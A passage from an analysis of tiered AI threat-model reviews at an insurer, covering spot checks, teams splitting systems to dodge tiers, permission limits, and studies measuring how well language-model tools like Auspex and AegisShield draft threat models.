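The tier questions, like the risk criteria, mostly concern facts that a reviewer can look up. The size of the worst loss is easier to understate, so someone in finance could supply that figure for any system near a limit.

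Spot checks are also useful, mostly for estimating how many systems are in the wrong tier. Suppose the reviewer picks 14 of the year's 70 low-tier systems at random and spends half a day on each, or about 56 hours in total. If seven of the 70 are in the wrong tier, the reviewer has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of them. If the reviewer finds several, the insurer should recheck all 70 and rewrite the questions that teams got wrong.

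The same checks are a weak deterrent. A team that hides a permission has a four in five chance of escaping the check and saving 40 hours. Honesty would be the better bet only if the penalty for getting caught exceeded 160 hours, on top of the time spent writing the document, and few companies would impose that. Extending the nightly comparison of live settings to every low-tier form would take less effort.

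A team can also split a risky system into parts that look safe. Suppose the claims team registers two tools. One reads customers' emails and recommends a payment, but can't pay anyone. The other makes payments, but reads only the first tool's recommendations. Each might avoid the high tier on its own, although together they do what the claims agent does. Mozilla allows teams to assess parts of a large service separately and treats different owners as a sign that they should. That is sensible for a short meeting, but the insurer also needs a rule that if one system acts on another's output without a person approving each action, both take the tier they would have as a single system.

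Low-risk systems can become riskier after approval. The press office might ask for the summaries by email, then want the tool to answer brokers' replies, and then connect it to the customer database to make its answers more useful. The tool would then carry much the same risk as the claims agent with email.

The insurer can prevent much of this by limiting the permissions in each tier. An account in the low tier can't access confidential data or outgoing email, and a request for either opens the form for the next tier. The team keeps its existing tool while it completes the form, so moving up a tier doesn't disrupt work for the people already using it. Permission limits are more reliable than asking teams to report changes, because a new permission doesn't work until someone has reviewed it.

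Limiting a tool's permissions doesn't reveal changes in how people use it. If the press office stops reading the originals and copies the summaries into its newsletter, every setting stays the same, but a false summary now reaches brokers unchecked. The page therefore has an expiry date, when the owner has to say what people now do with the output, and a reviewer can ask one of the users whether that's true.

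### Whether language models remove the cost

If a language model could write a good threat model in minutes, there would be less reason for tiers. Crossman and colleagues say that Auspex, their tool at JPMorgan Chase, can do this. Grofsky reports that his tool, AegisShield, produces a report with threats, ratings, mitigations and test cases in less than 10 minutes. In TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI*, a Gartner analyst claims, without giving data, that AI makes threat modeling faster and easier to scale but still needs human oversight.

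The tools clearly produce text quickly. The harder questions are how many real threats they miss and how many false ones they add.

Crossman and colleagues ran Auspex on the diagrams of eight real banking systems and showed the results to the experts who had modelled those systems by hand. The experts judged 85 of the 246 threats (35%) to be false positives, meaning they weren't actual threats or weren't possible. Most of the experts still thought the tool improved their work. They had volunteered for the study, though, and only one expert judged each system. The study didn't count the threats the tool missed. It also used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the share of false positives has probably fallen.

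*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* tests threat modeling tools on a deliberately vulnerable banking application with 63 known flaws. Given the application's diagram, the paper's own tool, which used GPT-5, identified threats covering 46 of the flaws. With one more piece of documentation it covered 54, and with two more it covered 52, so extra material didn't always help. Merging those last two results raised the total to 58. Microsoft's older tool, which works from fixed rules, covered 35 and missed all 10 flaws in the application's AI customer support.

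This is an impressive result for a design-stage analysis, but it leaves five flaws that nobody would have looked for. The evaluation did not penalise false positives, because a threat with no matching flaw counted as valid if it fitted the threat framework. A tool could therefore improve its score by listing more threats. The model might also have seen the applications during training, although they were renamed to reduce this risk.

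Grofsky's "85.4% success rate" for AegisShield is the share of 8,100 generated threats that the tool could match to an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. It isn't the share of a system's threats that the tool found. In 93 cases, the model generated an identifier that isn't in the catalogue.

Grofsky also compared the generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 published case studies, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.51, but each expert threat was compared with several generated ones, so many low scores are expected. However, Grofsky counted a batch of generated threats as successful if just one scored at least 0.7 against an expert threat, so a batch could pass while missing nearly everything else the experts had found.

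Other studies also find the drafts useful but incomplete. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but lacked experts' depth and reliability. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling".

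A machine-drafted threat model can also look better than it is. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-mini met every criterion for a threat model report, while open-source models mostly fell short. But a report could get full marks for its threats by listing five distinct ones and documenting them completely, so completed sections are now even weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the system.

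Agreement between models isn't strong evidence either. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports that different models gave consistent results when they analysed privacy threats to two AI systems. That suggests the method is repeatable, but two models that learned from similar texts could still overlook the same threat.

Even a good draft leaves much of the work to people. Suppose a full document takes 40 hours without a tool, and a tool drafts the description and the threats. If the team spends 15 minutes checking each of 31 threats, about the number that Auspex produced for each system, the checking takes almost eight hours.

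| Task | By hand | With a machine draft |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and check its permissions | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Find threats and write them up, or check the draft | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| Test the mitigations | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| Settle the assumptions and residual risk | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| **Total** | **40 hours** | **30 hours** |
| **Cost** | **$4,800** | **$3,600** |

Cutting the cost by a quarter is worthwhile for the claims agent, but it doesn't justify a full threat model for the press-release tool. Even a document that took only four hours would cost $480, more than twice the tool's expected loss. An agent that could also run the tests would save more, but the insurer would have to give it access to the payment check and write a threat model for that access.

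Quickly generated drafts may also lengthen the review queue. If every team can generate 31 threats in a few minutes, the reviewer receives many more pages, and about a third of the entries could be wrong. The insurer should therefore require the team to accept or reject each threat, with a reason, before submission. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest good tests for what to keep. A useful entry identifies the design flaw and proposes a mitigation, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system.

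Drafting tools probably help most in the middle tier, where a team often has no security expert and would otherwise write a short list from memory. The claims agent's team could write its own list first, then run the tool two or three times to look for threats it had missed. This would take longer than starting with the tool's draft, but people who start from a tidy list of 31 threats may not look very hard for more.
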